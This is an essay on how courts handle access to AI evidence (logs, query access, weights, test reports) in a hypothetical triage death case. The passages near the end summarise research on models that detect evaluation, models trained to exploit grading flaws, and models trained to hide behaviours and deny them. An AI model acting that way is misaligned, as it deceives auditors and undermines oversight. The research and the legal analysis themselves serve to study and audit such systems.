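A judge may have good reasons to refuse part of a proper request. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Sarah Cen, Hannah Ismael and Lucia Zheng collected the objections that companies raise in American lawsuits. Trade secrecy is a common one. Meta, for example, said it withheld the mix of data behind its Llama 2 model for competitive reasons. The triage developer could say the same about a retired model, since its successor probably shares much of the design.

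Other people's privacy is a separate concern. In the *New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI objected on privacy grounds to keeping its users' conversations as evidence, but the court ordered it to keep them and, in December 2025, to produce 20 million anonymised logs. A triage system's logs contain the symptoms of patients uninvolved in the dispute, and removing their names may not be enough to hide who they are.

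Security matters most for the weights. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and no court order can reliably get the copies back. The burden of complying can also be a fair objection. OpenAI complained that the newspapers' lawyers had asked it to admit or deny nearly 500 million statements. But a court may have little evidence of that burden besides the company's word. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a judge rejected as disproportionate authors' request for the raw data behind one of Meta's training sets, relying on a technical paper in which Meta had called that data massive.

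These interests justify caution about disclosing weights, training data and complete logs. They are much weaker reasons to withhold a table of test results for patients with chest pain, which costs little to copy, need not identify anyone and does not let a rival run the model. Courts can also protect secret material while letting some people examine it.

### American courts that kept software closed

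American rulings show how this restraint can work. In 2012, prosecutors in Los Angeles County charged Martell Chubbs with a 1977 murder. Their DNA evidence relied on TrueAllele, the program at issue in *Pickett*. Tashea reports in *Trade secret privilege is bad for criminal justice* that the trial judge allowed the defence to examine the source code under a protective order, but the developer refused to provide it. The prosecution challenged the order, and the California Court of Appeal ruled in its favour in *People v. Chubbs CA2/4* (2015).

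The appeal court wanted a specific explanation of why the defence needed the code. It noted that a defence declaration showed a good understanding of TrueAllele's method, which patents and published articles described, and thought this undercut the claimed need for the code. It also accepted published validation studies as a way to assess the program's reliability. Mark Perlin, who developed TrueAllele, had produced much of the validation evidence, had a financial interest in the program and testified for the prosecution. The opinion is unpublished, so lawyers in California generally cannot cite it as precedent.

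TrueAllele's maker, Cybergenetics (2022), has since published the results of nine calculations on the Chubbs data, made with different programs, versions and methods. Each side could use these results. All nine favoured the prosecution, but the strength of the match ranged from about ten thousand to one to more than a quintillion to one. Two versions of a program called LikeLTD gave results that differed more than a thousandfold. The defence could not have worked out from a description of the general method which of these numbers to expect. Chubbs pleaded no contest in 2016, so no jury resolved the matter.

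Another California appeal court went further. Justia's *California v. Superior Court (Dominguez)* (2018) records that it told a trial judge to deny a defendant access to STRmix, another program that analyses DNA mixtures, along with its source code and the developer's internal validation studies. Those studies are the closest equivalent to the test reports that the triage family would want most.

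*State v. Loomis* (2016) concerned the use of software in sentencing. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges arising from a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores among other factors and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the program's scientific validity without knowing how it weighed the factors behind its scores.

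The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that he had enough information. He could dispute the scores and check the inputs, which came from his criminal record and a questionnaire, and earlier studies had found the program reasonably accurate. But the court required future reports to include a warning to judges that the program was proprietary, that its scores relied on data about groups and that nobody had validated it on Wisconsin's population.

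By that standard, the triage family might need only the nurse's entry, the ranking and some published studies. But the family cannot tell from one input and one output whether the system regularly underrates chest pain or made a rare mistake, and a study of patients elsewhere may be weak evidence about this hospital's patients.

Chubbs's experience was typical. Cen, Ismael and Zheng studied TrueAllele because it has come up in more than fifty criminal proceedings at hearings on whether to admit scientific evidence. They identified 24 proceedings in which the parties actively disputed access to the source code. Courts declined to compel disclosure in 21 of them.

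The grouping was meant to show whether the legal test made a difference. Under the *Frye* test, which asks whether specialists generally accept a method, state courts refused access in 12 of 13 cases. State courts applying the *Daubert* test refused it in all three of theirs, although that test also considers whether a method is testable and how often it errs, which might be expected to favour disclosure. A federal court applying *Daubert* granted access in the only case it heard. Courts in Georgia and Virginia, which applied their own states' tests, heard the other seven cases and ordered disclosure in one.

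Cen, Ismael and Zheng conclude that courts tend to refuse disclosure whichever test they apply. Four *Daubert* cases are too few to show that this holds for every test, although the overall pattern of refusal is clear. The 21 refusals are also weaker evidence than 21 independent judgments would be. The *Pickett* court found that the earlier rulings had all relied uncritically on the same evidence from the developer, and compared them to a "house of cards". The three orders for disclosure are among the more recent decisions, so judges may be changing their minds. The survey covers only criminal cases about a single conventional program, so it is at best a rough guide to a civil claim about a trained model.

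### Having to justify access without having it

The main criticism of the restrictive view is that it can be circular, because the family must show why they need the evidence and may be unable to do so without it. Cen, Ismael and Zheng call the result the "privatization of proof", in which a private company controls the proof and can demand a justification for access while withholding the evidence needed to provide one.

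In *Chubbs*, the defence's good understanding of the method counted against its request, but a poor understanding could have led the court to call the request speculative. Pickett could point to an error in another DNA program only because a federal court had ordered disclosure of that program's code in an earlier case, so one defendant's access depended on another's. The triage family would struggle to make the same argument if no court had ever ordered disclosure of a comparable system.

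The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination lawsuit over software that screens job applicants, have had similar trouble getting evidence. They asked for the data from Workday's bias evaluations, and the judge accepted Workday's statement that none existed, although the company's fact sheet mentioned statistical testing for bias. The plaintiffs also asked for records of how real applicants had fared. Workday said these belonged to the employers who used its software, and the employers sent the plaintiffs back to Workday.

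*Baljak*, with its objection to an unattainable standard of proof, gives this criticism some legal force under Article 6.

One possible reply is that a court can leave the software closed but stop a party from relying on it against the other side. In Houston, teachers challenged a school district that used secret software to score them and could dismiss those with low scores. In 2017 a federal judge said the right remedy was to overturn the policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact", and the district later agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify. This protected the teachers because the district needed the scores to act against them. It would do less for the triage family, who would still have to prove their claim even if a judge stopped the developer from relying on secret tests.

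Staged disclosure is a better reply. The family would need only a plausible claim to get a first set of material that is less sensitive and cheap to produce. If that material suggested a problem, it would justify a request for more. An American court did something similar in *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), an employment case in which many relevant emails were on backup tapes that were expensive to restore. The court used a sample to estimate how useful the rest would be before allowing a larger search. But the employee had to pay part of the cost, which the triage family might not be able to afford.

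Much depends on who decides where the first stage ends. In *Huskey v. State Farm*, two Black homeowners accuse the insurer of examining Black customers' claims more closely than other customers' claims. The first stage produced about 14,700 pages and confirmed that the company used nearly two dozen automated tools. But the company's witnesses did not have to explain how the tools worked, because that was outside the first stage. The company then tried to move the case forward before the second stage could begin, but in June 2025 the judge refused to allow it.

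The estate of Gene Lokken and others sued UnitedHealth over software that predicts how long patients need care. UnitedHealth proposed that the first stage of the case cover only whether the software had replaced doctors in decisions about the named patients, which would have postponed any examination of the software's effect on other patients. The judge rejected the plan because it would "create more problems than it would solve".

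Staged disclosure can avoid this circularity if the first stage includes the material that would justify a second. For the triage family, the first stage would have to include the log of the man's visit, the chest-pain results for the version that ranked him and the developer's record of why it replaced that version. If these showed nothing worrying, a judge could reasonably refuse to let the family query the model, and the trial could still be fair, but refusing would be much harder to defend if they showed that the version often missed heart attacks. The developer would also have to keep the old version throughout.

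A supporter of the restrictive view can accept all this, since national law would still set the stages and the weights might stay closed throughout. But they would have to give up rulings like *Dominguez*, because the first stage needs to include a developer's internal validation studies.

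## Whether protections for the accused extend to a claimant

Much of the argument for examining a model relies on judgments about people accused of crimes. A developer can answer that nobody is prosecuting the triage family, so those judgments give the family little support. *Dombo Beheer* partly supports this answer, because the European Court of Human Rights said there that states have "greater latitude" in civil cases than in criminal ones.

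The Court based the remark on the structure of Article 6, in which paragraphs 2 and 3 give the presumption of innocence and the list of defence rights only to people charged with an offence. But in the same passage, the Court said that these paragraphs have "a certain relevance" outside criminal law.

The European Court of Human Rights was more specific in *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019), where a supermarket had secretly filmed workers and then dismissed them for theft. The Grand Chamber repeated that states have more latitude in civil cases, but said it could draw inspiration from principles from criminal cases when deciding whether a civil trial was fair. It then asked much the same questions as in *Schenk* and found no violation of Article 6, partly because the workers had been able to see the recordings and dispute their authenticity.

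Most protections for the accused therefore have a civil counterpart, but a weaker one:

| Protection | For a person accused of a crime | For a civil claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning witnesses and experts | An express right | Part of a fair hearing, which a judge may limit for sufficient reasons |
| Seeing unfiled material | The prosecution must disclose relevant material that the authorities hold | The opponent has no general duty to disclose, so the claimant must ask for an order |
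| Time and facilities to prepare | An express right | A reasonable opportunity to present the case |
| Free legal help | A right if the accused cannot pay and justice requires it | Only where the claimant could not otherwise present the case effectively |
| Burden of proof | The prosecution must prove guilt | The claimant must usually prove the claim |

For Article 6 to apply, the European Court of Human Rights also requires a genuine and serious dispute over a right that national law at least arguably recognises. The triage family easily meet this condition because every European legal system allows some claim for a death caused by negligence. Someone a chatbot has merely offended may have no such right, and Article 6 does not create one.

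### *Steel and Morris*: two campaigners sued by McDonald's

The clearest case of unequal resources between private parties is *Steel and Morris v. the United Kingdom* (2005). McDonald's sued Helen Steel and David Morris for libel over a leaflet that attacked the company's food, treatment of workers and effect on the environment. Steel worked part-time in a bar, and Morris was an unemployed former postman. English law required them to prove that the leaflet's claims were true, and the legal aid scheme did not cover libel.

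The trial lasted 313 court days and involved about 130 witnesses and 40,000 pages of documents. McDonald's had a team of specialist lawyers. Steel and Morris mostly represented themselves, with donations and occasional help from volunteers. They could not afford the daily transcripts. McDonald's gave them free copies for a time, but stopped when they refused to promise to use the copies only for the trial.

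The British government pointed out that the judges had given the two campaigners a good deal of help and leeway. The European Court of Human Rights held that neither this nor the volunteers' help could replace sustained representation by an experienced lawyer who knew the case. It found that refusing legal aid had contributed to an unacceptable inequality of arms, but said the state did not have to fund complete equality between the parties.

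A sympathetic judge might not notice that a test report leaves out patients over 80, so the triage family still needs its technical adviser. If the case is too complex for the family to present without one, *Steel and Morris* supports a request for public funding.

In *Airey v. Ireland* (1979), the Court had already found a violation where a woman could not afford a lawyer to bring a case for legal separation from her husband. This weakens the objection that Steel and Morris were defendants who had not chosen to go to court, though the Court did mention that fact. A developer could better object that both judgments concerned help from the state. The Steel and Morris judgment did not require McDonald's to give its opponents anything, and a family with a publicly funded expert may still have no model for the expert to examine.

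### When one party cannot check the data or the software

A recent civil judgment is more relevant to the problem of closed evidence because it concerned ByLock, the messaging application in *Yalçınkaya*. İ.Ç. taught history at a university in Ankara and lost the job under an emergency decree in August 2016. According to *European rights court rules Turkey violated lecturer’s fair trial rights*, by the Stockholm Center for Freedom, which exiled Turkish journalists founded, the university at first cited only the decree. When İ.Ç. went to court, the university said that Türkiye's Council of Higher Education had reported İ.Ç.'s name on a list of ByLock users.

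In March 2017 İ.Ç. asked the court to obtain the information and documents behind that report. The judges refused without explanation and upheld the dismissal. In *İ.Ç. v. Türkiye* (January 2026), the European Court of Human Rights found that this had created a fundamental imbalance, because the employer and the government could rely on undisclosed allegations that the lecturer had no real chance to contest. The national courts should have examined such serious allegations with particular care. Three weeks later, in *Kandemir v. Türkiye*, the Court again found a violation because Turkish judges had not properly reviewed a dismissal from the state research council.

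İ.Ç. faced no criminal charge in those proceedings, so the Court's demand for careful scrutiny of untested electronic evidence extends beyond the accused. The national court erred by accepting the allegation without asking for any document or technical data to support it. That gives a civil litigant good grounds to demand the material behind an allegation, but not a right to the raw data from the ByLock server.

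The judgment would most help an employee dismissed because an AI system flagged them for fraud. The employer would be relying on the flag, as the university relied on the list, and would have to let the employee contest it. Like the ruling for the Houston teachers, the judgment would help the triage family less, because their opponent might not rely on the system's output at all.

Two Dutch rulings went further on software itself. The AERIUS program calculates how much nitrogen from farms, traffic and industry reaches protected nature areas. Dutch authorities used it to decide whether to grant farms permits, and environmental groups challenged some of those permits in court. In May 2017 the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, warned that such software could be a "black box" to outsiders and leave them in an unequal position in court. It required the authorities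 to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the calculations, completely and in good time, without waiting for a request.

In August 2018 the Dutch Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to computer-generated home valuations. If an owner wants to check and dispute a valuation, the authority must let them inspect the choices, data and assumptions behind it. The owner has to ask but does not have to find a mistake first, which avoids the circular demand for justification that defeated the defence in *Chubbs*.

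In the triage case, one of those choices would be the cut-off, meaning how likely a heart attack had to be before the system ranked a patient as urgent. The data would include the patients the developer used to set that cut-off. If few of them had described their symptoms the way the nurse recorded in this case, the family could make a specific criticism without seeing the weights.

However, both rulings were against public authorities, which have to justify their decisions to the people affected. A private developer has no such duty to a patient. The valuation case may not have come under Article 6, because homeowners pay tax based on these valuations, and in *Ferrazzini v. Italy* (2001) the European Court of Human Rights held that ordinary tax disputes are not "civil". The Dutch rulings are evidence that courts can demand transparency about software outside criminal law, but not that the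 Convention obliges them to. They also dealt with programs whose assumptions people had chosen and could list, which is only partly true of a trained model.

### Criminal proceedings: the accused user

In a criminal case, the protections depend on a person's role. An accused doctor who followed an AI system's bad recommendation, or an accused driver whose car failed to brake, will want to blame the system. Both have full defence rights, but the records they need belong to a company that is not on trial.

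In *Iskrenović*, a case about a refused defence witness and video footage, the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. By the same reasoning, a driver could ask for the record of what the car detected in the ten seconds before a crash.

Prosecutors will often ask the manufacturer to interpret that record, because nobody else can read it easily. But the manufacturer may face a claim, or even a charge, if the car was at fault. A court that treated the manufacturer's engineer as a neutral expert would repeat the mistake in *Bönisch*, where the court appointed the person who wrote the incriminating report as its expert. The driver should at least get the data in a form that another expert can read.

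The police may also seize far more than anyone can read. In *Sigurður Einarsson*, the case about e-discovery software, the defendants included the former chairman and chief executive of Kaupthing, an Icelandic bank that collapsed in 2008. Investigators searched a huge collection of seized files, tagged those that looked relevant, and chose the documents for the case file from the tagged ones.

The European Court of Human Rights found that the refusal to allow further searches of the tagged files, which the investigators had seen but the defence had not, raised an issue under Article 6. It added that letting the defence help set the criteria for relevance would be an important safeguard.

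*Rook v. Germany* (2019) shows how much access to the evidence can be enough. Michael Rook, a manager at an electronics retailer, was on trial for taking bribes. The authorities had recorded about 45,000 telephone calls and gathered some 14 million electronic files. Rook's lawyers could examine the material at police premises and later received copies of the files. They complained that they had too little time to review it all. The Court found no violation, and said that in a case of this size the defence need not have the chance to read or listen to every item.

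Neither judgment was about a civil claim, but the point about search criteria applies well to one. If a judge orders the triage developer to search its internal messages for "chest pain", the search will miss messages that say only "ACS", the medical abbreviation for acute coronary syndrome. The family's cardiologist would think of that term immediately, but the developer's lawyers have no reason to. Letting the family propose search terms takes little effort and does not require the developer to hand over its whole archive.

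### The accused developer

If prosecutors charge the developer, the party with the most evidence also gets the strongest protection. The developer can question every witness and does not have to prove that its model was safe. It might also refuse to help the investigation, citing the right not to incriminate oneself, which the European Court of Human Rights treats as part of a fair criminal trial.

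The right not to incriminate oneself is narrower than a developer might hope. In *Saunders v. the United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation because prosecutors had used answers that a company director was legally compelled to give to inspectors. But it said the right does not generally cover material that exists independently of the suspect's will. In *De Legé v. the Netherlands* (2022), the tax authorities had forced a man to hand over documents about a foreign bank account. The Court found no violation because the authorities already knew that the documents existed, rather than demanding them on the chance that they did.

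By this reasoning, a prosecutor could probably compel the triage developer to produce the logs and a test report identified by name. Compelling an engineer who is a suspect to explain the ranking in writing would be much riskier, since the explanation would not exist until the engineer wrote it. A civil judge should consider this if a criminal case is also under way, because an order to explain the model to the family could produce statements that prosecutors would like to use. The developer could reasonably ask for a guarantee that prosecutors will not use them.

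### The victim who joins the prosecution

In France and many other European countries, victims can claim compensation by joining criminal proceedings as civil parties. This can appeal to a bereaved family because an investigating judge can search the developer's offices and the family may be able to read the resulting file.

In *Perez v. France* (2004), the Grand Chamber held that the civil limb of Article 6 applies to a civil party's complaint, even one that seeks only symbolic compensation, unless the person has given up their civil rights or wants only private revenge. The Convention gives no right to have somebody else prosecuted or convicted. Article 6(3)(d) does not apply to civil parties because they are not charged with an offence. The triage family would have the same general right to a fair hearing as in a civil court, and could see whatever national law allows civil parties to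 see.

They would also depend on officials they do not control. In *Fabbri and Others v. San Marino* (2024), the victims' civil claims went undecided because an investigating judge's inaction let the charges expire. A family that can afford it would be wise to start a separate civil claim, or at least to find out when the time limit for one runs out. Sometimes no investigation begins. In *Vidberg v. France*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in October 2026, a woman had filed a criminal complaint about her husband's death, but the authorities refused to open a judicial investigation because only the public prosecutor could start a case about the acts of soldiers on a foreign operation.

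### The duty to investigate a death

Article 2 of the Convention gives families of people who have died another basis for demanding answers. It protects the right to life, and the European Court of Human Rights has long held that it also requires states to investigate certain deaths effectively. *Baljak*, about the man whom soldiers led out of a basement, drew partly on that case law.

The duty is less demanding for deaths in medical care. In *Lopes de Sousa Fernandes v. Portugal* (2017), a man died after a nose operation and a series of complications, and his widow spent years in disciplinary, criminal and civil proceedings. The Grand Chamber held that a state must have an effective and independent system for finding out why a patient died, whether the hospital is public or private, and for holding those responsible to account. If nobody caused the death intentionally, civil proceedings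 may be enough. The Portuguese system failed this test, mainly because it took too long.

For the family in the triage case, Article 2 adds a duty on the state to establish the cause of death, which Article 6 does not contain. A state would struggle to meet this duty if its procedures could never discover why a triage system ranked a dying patient as low urgency, because its courts could not establish the cause of such deaths. The Court has not applied Article 2 to an AI system in any judgment discussed here, but doing so would require only a small extension of the medical cases.

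Speed is perhaps the greater practical benefit. A coroner or police officer can secure a copy of the model within days, while a family may need months to find a lawyer. The family must be able to take part in an investigation as far as necessary to protect their interests. But in *Ramsahai and Others v. the Netherlands* (2007), a police shooting case, the Grand Chamber said that relatives have no automatic right to see the police file as the investigation proceeds. The family might therefore know that investigators have preserved the evidence and still have to wait to examine it.

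The developer may keep that evidence in another country. In *Güzelyurtlu and Others v. Cyprus and Turkey* (2019), a case about three murders, the Grand Chamber held that states must take reasonable steps to cooperate when an investigation crosses a border. A European prosecutor who needed logs from a server in California would similarly have to try the available legal channels, although the Convention does not oblige the United States to respond to the request.

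Article 2 does not help people whose lives were never at risk, such as a job applicant whom a screening system rejected. It also does not require a full criminal investigation every time a model makes a mistake. The case for one is strongest where the developer knew of a lethal fault and left the system running.

### When a claimant has agreed to arbitration

All these protections depend on the dispute reaching a court or a public investigation. Many terms of service instead send disputes to arbitration, in which the parties pay a private arbitrator to decide. In September 2025 a mother told a US Senate subcommittee that the chatbot company Character.AI had tried to force her family's claim into arbitration because her son had accepted its terms at 15.

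The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Jiitee Työt Oy v. Finland* (2026) sets out when such an agreement waives rights under Article 6. Two companies disagreed over repairs to railway tunnels. Their contracts contained arbitration clauses, and once the dispute arose they chose a fast procedure in which the arbitrator gives no reasons unless a party asks for them. At a meeting where Jiitee had two lawyers, both companies said they did not need reasons. The arbitrator then emailed to ask whether either had changed its mind, and neither asked for reasons before the deadline.

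The arbitrator ordered Jiitee to pay about 330,000 euros and a further 88,000 in legal costs, without giving reasons. Jiitee asked the Finnish courts to annul the award, arguing that no judge could tell whether the arbitrator had considered its case or acted arbitrarily. The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found no violation.

A waiver (the giving up of a right) must be free, lawful and unequivocal, and waiving some rights also requires minimum safeguards. Jiitee had acted freely, and Finnish law allowed awards without reasons. The company had agreed more than once, with legal advice. It could also have asked a court to set the award aside on other grounds, for instance if the arbitrator had not given it enough opportunity to present its case.

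By contrast, a person who ticks a box to open a chatbot account agrees before anything has gone wrong, probably without reading the arbitration clause or taking legal advice. National law may also forbid the clause, since EU consumer law treats some compulsory arbitration terms as potentially unfair. A court in a Convention state would have good reason to doubt that such a person had unequivocally given up the right to sue over a serious injury.

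Whether someone freely chose arbitration depends on the alternatives. In *Mutu and Pechstein v. Switzerland* (2018), the speed skater Claudia Pechstein had to accept arbitration or give up her profession. The Court treated the arbitration as compulsory, so it had to meet the standards of Article 6, and found a violation because she had not had a public hearing. Someone who dislikes one chatbot's terms can usually choose another, but a job applicant cannot choose the employer's screening software, and a person seeking help for chest pain does not compare triage systems first.

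The European Court of Human Rights notes that people who validly agree to arbitration do not automatically waive all their rights under Article 6. In *Beg S.p.a. v. Italy* (2021), a company had voluntarily accepted arbitration but not an arbitrator with past ties to its opponent's parent company, and the Court found a violation. By the same logic, a claimant who agreed to arbitrate has not agreed to do without the logs. *Jiitee* allows a party to give up the explanation of a decision, but that is different from giving up the evidence needed to argue the case.

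The triage family have signed nothing with the developer, so an arbitration clause in the developer's contract with the hospital should not stop them from suing. But it could still deprive them of information. The Finnish government said in *Jiitee* that one advantage of an award without reasons is that it protects business secrets. If the hospital and the developer resolved their own dispute about the man's death with such an award, the arbitrator could decide which of them was to blame, and the family might never learn why.

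## What weights, logs and test results can each prove

A judge who agrees to open a developer's evidence still has to decide which parts to open. Developers guard the weights most closely, so it is tempting to assume that the weights would prove the most. In the triage case a good log would probably prove more. The family have to show how the system ranked this patient and whether it would rank a similar patient the same way. If they claim negligence, they also have to show what the developer knew or should have known. Different evidence bears on each question:

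| Evidence | What it can help prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | What the nurse typed, what the system answered and when | Why the model gave that answer |
| Query access | Whether the failure recurs, and how often | What anyone at the company knew |
| Weights | Which parts of the input drove the answer, and whether a change to the model would have prevented it | What happened that night |
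| Evaluation data and internal reports | What the developer knew, and when | Whether the known fault caused this death |

### The record of the incident

A useful log entry would contain the nurse's exact words, the ranking, the time and the model version. It would also contain the system prompt, which is the standing instructions that the developer or hospital adds to every request without the nurse seeing them. An entry of "chest pain, sweating, left arm numb" would give the nurse most of her defence, while "sore chest after gym" would give the developer a good part of its own.

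Logs contain only what somebody chose to keep. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* describes *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), a dispute over Chinook, a program that displays visa applicants' details to immigration officers. Officials deleted its spreadsheets every day. The government called Chinook a mere interface. The court accepted that the officer had decided freely and did not grant access to the officer's working notes. A hospital could similarly say the triage system only advised the nurse. The family would then need to know what the nurse saw on the screen, because a nurse may be less likely to question a ranking that comes with no reasons or warnings.

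The dispute over a fatal crash in Florida depended partly on a record that Tesla, the developer, said it did not have. In April 2019, George McGee dropped his phone while driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. According to Claims Journal (2026), he was bending to look for it when the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV, killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured Dillon Angulo.

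*Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash. Then a hacker found it* (*Washington Post*, 2025) reported that the car had sent a record of the collision to Tesla's servers within minutes and then deleted its own copy. An expert working for the plaintiffs recovered traces of the file from the car's computer, and Tesla then found the record on its servers. The data indicated that the system had detected an obstacle ahead. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had not hidden anything on purpose.

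The recovered data made it harder to blame the crash on McGee alone, though it did not excuse him. In August 2025 the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. It ordered the company to pay 243 million dollars, including 200 million in punitive damages, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. The jury had also seen internal company evidence and considered how Tesla marketed Autopilot, as the news site Electrek pointed out, so nobody can say how much the crash data contributed to the verdict.

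Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber and its allies filed a brief in July arguing that the verdict would create a duty to fit non-standard safety features and that the punitive award was excessive. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed another brief for Tesla the same day. The Chamber's objections concern product liability and damages, so a ruling on them might not address the dispute over the missing data.

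The Benavides plaintiffs could look for the file because the car itself had once stored it. A hospital that uses the triage system over the internet has no comparable device. Its own computers may hold some traces, but for the rest the family would depend on what the developer says is on its servers.

### What the AI Act requires companies to record and report

The EU's AI Act will require some of this record-keeping. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically over their lifetime, and both developers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The Act describes what the logs are for, such as helping to identify risks, but for most systems it does not list what each entry must contain, so a developer might comply without storing the nurse's exact words. The logs could also be deleted after six months, before a bereaved family has found a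 lawyer.

Under the AI Act, the developer must report a serious incident to the authorities once it finds a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It has at most 15 days after learning of the incident, or 10 if somebody died. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the causes. This rule would help the family in the triage case more than the report, which goes to a regulator. But if the triage system counts as a medical device, the Act requires the developer to report only breaches of fundamental rights, and deaths are reported under the separate rules for medical devices.

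The main duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. That year EU legislators agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list, which include emergency triage, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement does not mention the article on incident reporting, but that article covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect until the rules that define them apply. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to track and report serious incidents since August 2025.

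For a death in December 2026, the family could not yet rely on the Act's logging rules. They would depend on any logs the developer had kept for its own reasons or because medical or contract law required it.

### Why running the model again may not reproduce the incident

An expert who enters the same data into an ordinary program can expect the same result. Some triage systems also work this way, so a single run on the right version would be enough to establish what the model does with the nurse's entry. Systems built on language models usually don't work this way, and the same entry can produce different results.

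Random sampling is one reason a model can give different answers to the same question. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and the software then picks one partly by chance. An operator can turn this off so that the software always picks the most likely option, but the answers may still differ. Horace He (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, asked one model the same question 1,000 times with random sampling turned off and got 80 different answers. Servers process several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects how the computer rounds its sums. A tiny rounding difference can change which word is chosen, and the rest of the answer then diverges. After He changed the software to remove this effect, all 1,000 answers matched. An expert who tests the triage model on a quiet server may therefore not reproduce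 the answers it gave on a busy night in the emergency department.

The expert may also be testing a different system from the one that ranked the man. The developer may have retired that version, or kept the same weights and rewritten the system prompt. Adding a line such as "avoid sending patients to urgent care unnecessarily" could change many rankings even with the same model. If the system could look up a patient's history or a hospital database, their contents may also have changed. The version number in the log would not necessarily show any of these changes.

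Where the expert does have the right version and settings, the number of runs matters a great deal. Suppose the system ranks the dead man's symptoms as low urgency in 0.2 per cent of runs. The chance that it makes no such error in *n* runs is 0.998 to the power of *n*. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing the error at least once, that figure must fall to 5 per cent:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.998) ≈ 1,496

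The expert therefore needs about 1,500 runs. With only 300, the expert has a 55 per cent chance of seeing no error, and the developer's lawyer might then argue that the failure in the log could not have happened.

By the same formula, a system that failed in 1 per cent of runs would still pass all 300 about one time in twenty. After 300 clean runs, the expert can therefore say only that the failure rate is probably below about 1 per cent. A common shortcut for estimating this limit is to divide three by the number of clean runs. For a system that handles 20,000 patients with similar symptoms a year, a failure rate of 1 per cent would mean 200 wrong rankings, while a rate of 0.2 per cent would mean 40.

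Finding a failure does not establish the exact failure rate either. If 10,000 runs produced 20 failures, the true rate would probably lie between about 0.12 and 0.31 per cent. These calculations also assume that the runs are independent and that the settings match those in the hospital. Because they cover only one set of symptoms, the expert needs to test many different patients, including people who describe their pain in unusual ways, to find out how often the system misses heart attacks in general.

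Most of these runs involve a short piece of text and should cost little, so a court has no good reason to accept only a handful. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models could often distinguish tests from real use, so the expert's inputs should look like ordinary hospital entries.

The rate still does not decide the case. The developer could call a failure in 0.2 per cent of runs an unavoidable accident and compare it with the mistakes that nurses make. The family could answer that a patient with textbook heart attack symptoms should not depend on chance at all, particularly if the developer could have added a rule that always flags those symptoms. Query access gives both sides a failure rate to argue about, which they would otherwise lack.

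### What experts can learn from the weights

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that an auditor who can only send queries may miss serious faults and will struggle to explain those they find. With the weights, an auditor can search more efficiently for inputs that cause failures, inspect the model's internal calculations and retrain it to see how its behaviour changes. The paper also argues that auditors should see documents about how the company built and tested the model.

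Since then, researchers have become better at reading those calculations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku handled several tasks. In one, they described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and abdominal pain and asked the model which other symptom to check for. It suggested one associated with pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although the prompt had not named that condition. The researchers found activity inside the model that corresponded to pre-eclampsia. When they suppressed that activity, the model suggested a symptom that suited a different diagnosis.

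A similar experiment would be valuable in the triage case. An expert who found that the model represented the man's age, and that this lowered his ranking, could suppress that part of the calculation and run the case again. If the ranking changed, that would be evidence of why the model underrated him, which neither the log nor a test score can provide. But the Anthropic researchers said their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they had built both the model and the tools. A court's expert might spend months on one ranking and still be unable to explain it.

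Evidence on whether weights reveal more than queries is mixed. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the way other software graded its answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send queries, failed. The comparison doesn't show how much the weights alone helped, because the successful teams also had the training data.

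*AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, was a larger test with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. An AI agent investigated them with different sets of tools. Tools for looking inside the models sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only sent queries. This weakens the 2024 argument, at least for discovering that a fault exists. But a human specialist might have made better use of the internal tools, and the researchers had planted the faults. The triage family's task is also easier than the agent's in one respect, because they already suspect a fault involving chest pain.

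The weights might also help a court decide whether the developer could have made a safer product. An expert could retrain a copy on a few hundred clearer examples of heart attacks and see whether the errors disappeared without causing many false alarms. If the fix was cheap and worked, it would weaken any claim by the developer that the failure was unavoidable. But the developer's own engineers may have already tried this, and checking their change record would cost much less than repeating the work.

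For most claims, the weights are useful in practice mainly because they preserve the version involved. Nobody can query that version later unless someone keeps the weights, but a neutral custodian can keep them without analysing them or giving them to the family.

### A model's own explanation

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the developer may log this text. If the triage log contained "patient is only 44, cardiac cause unlikely", the sentence would be worth following up. But it would be weak evidence of how the model reached its ranking, even though a lawyer might treat it as a confession.

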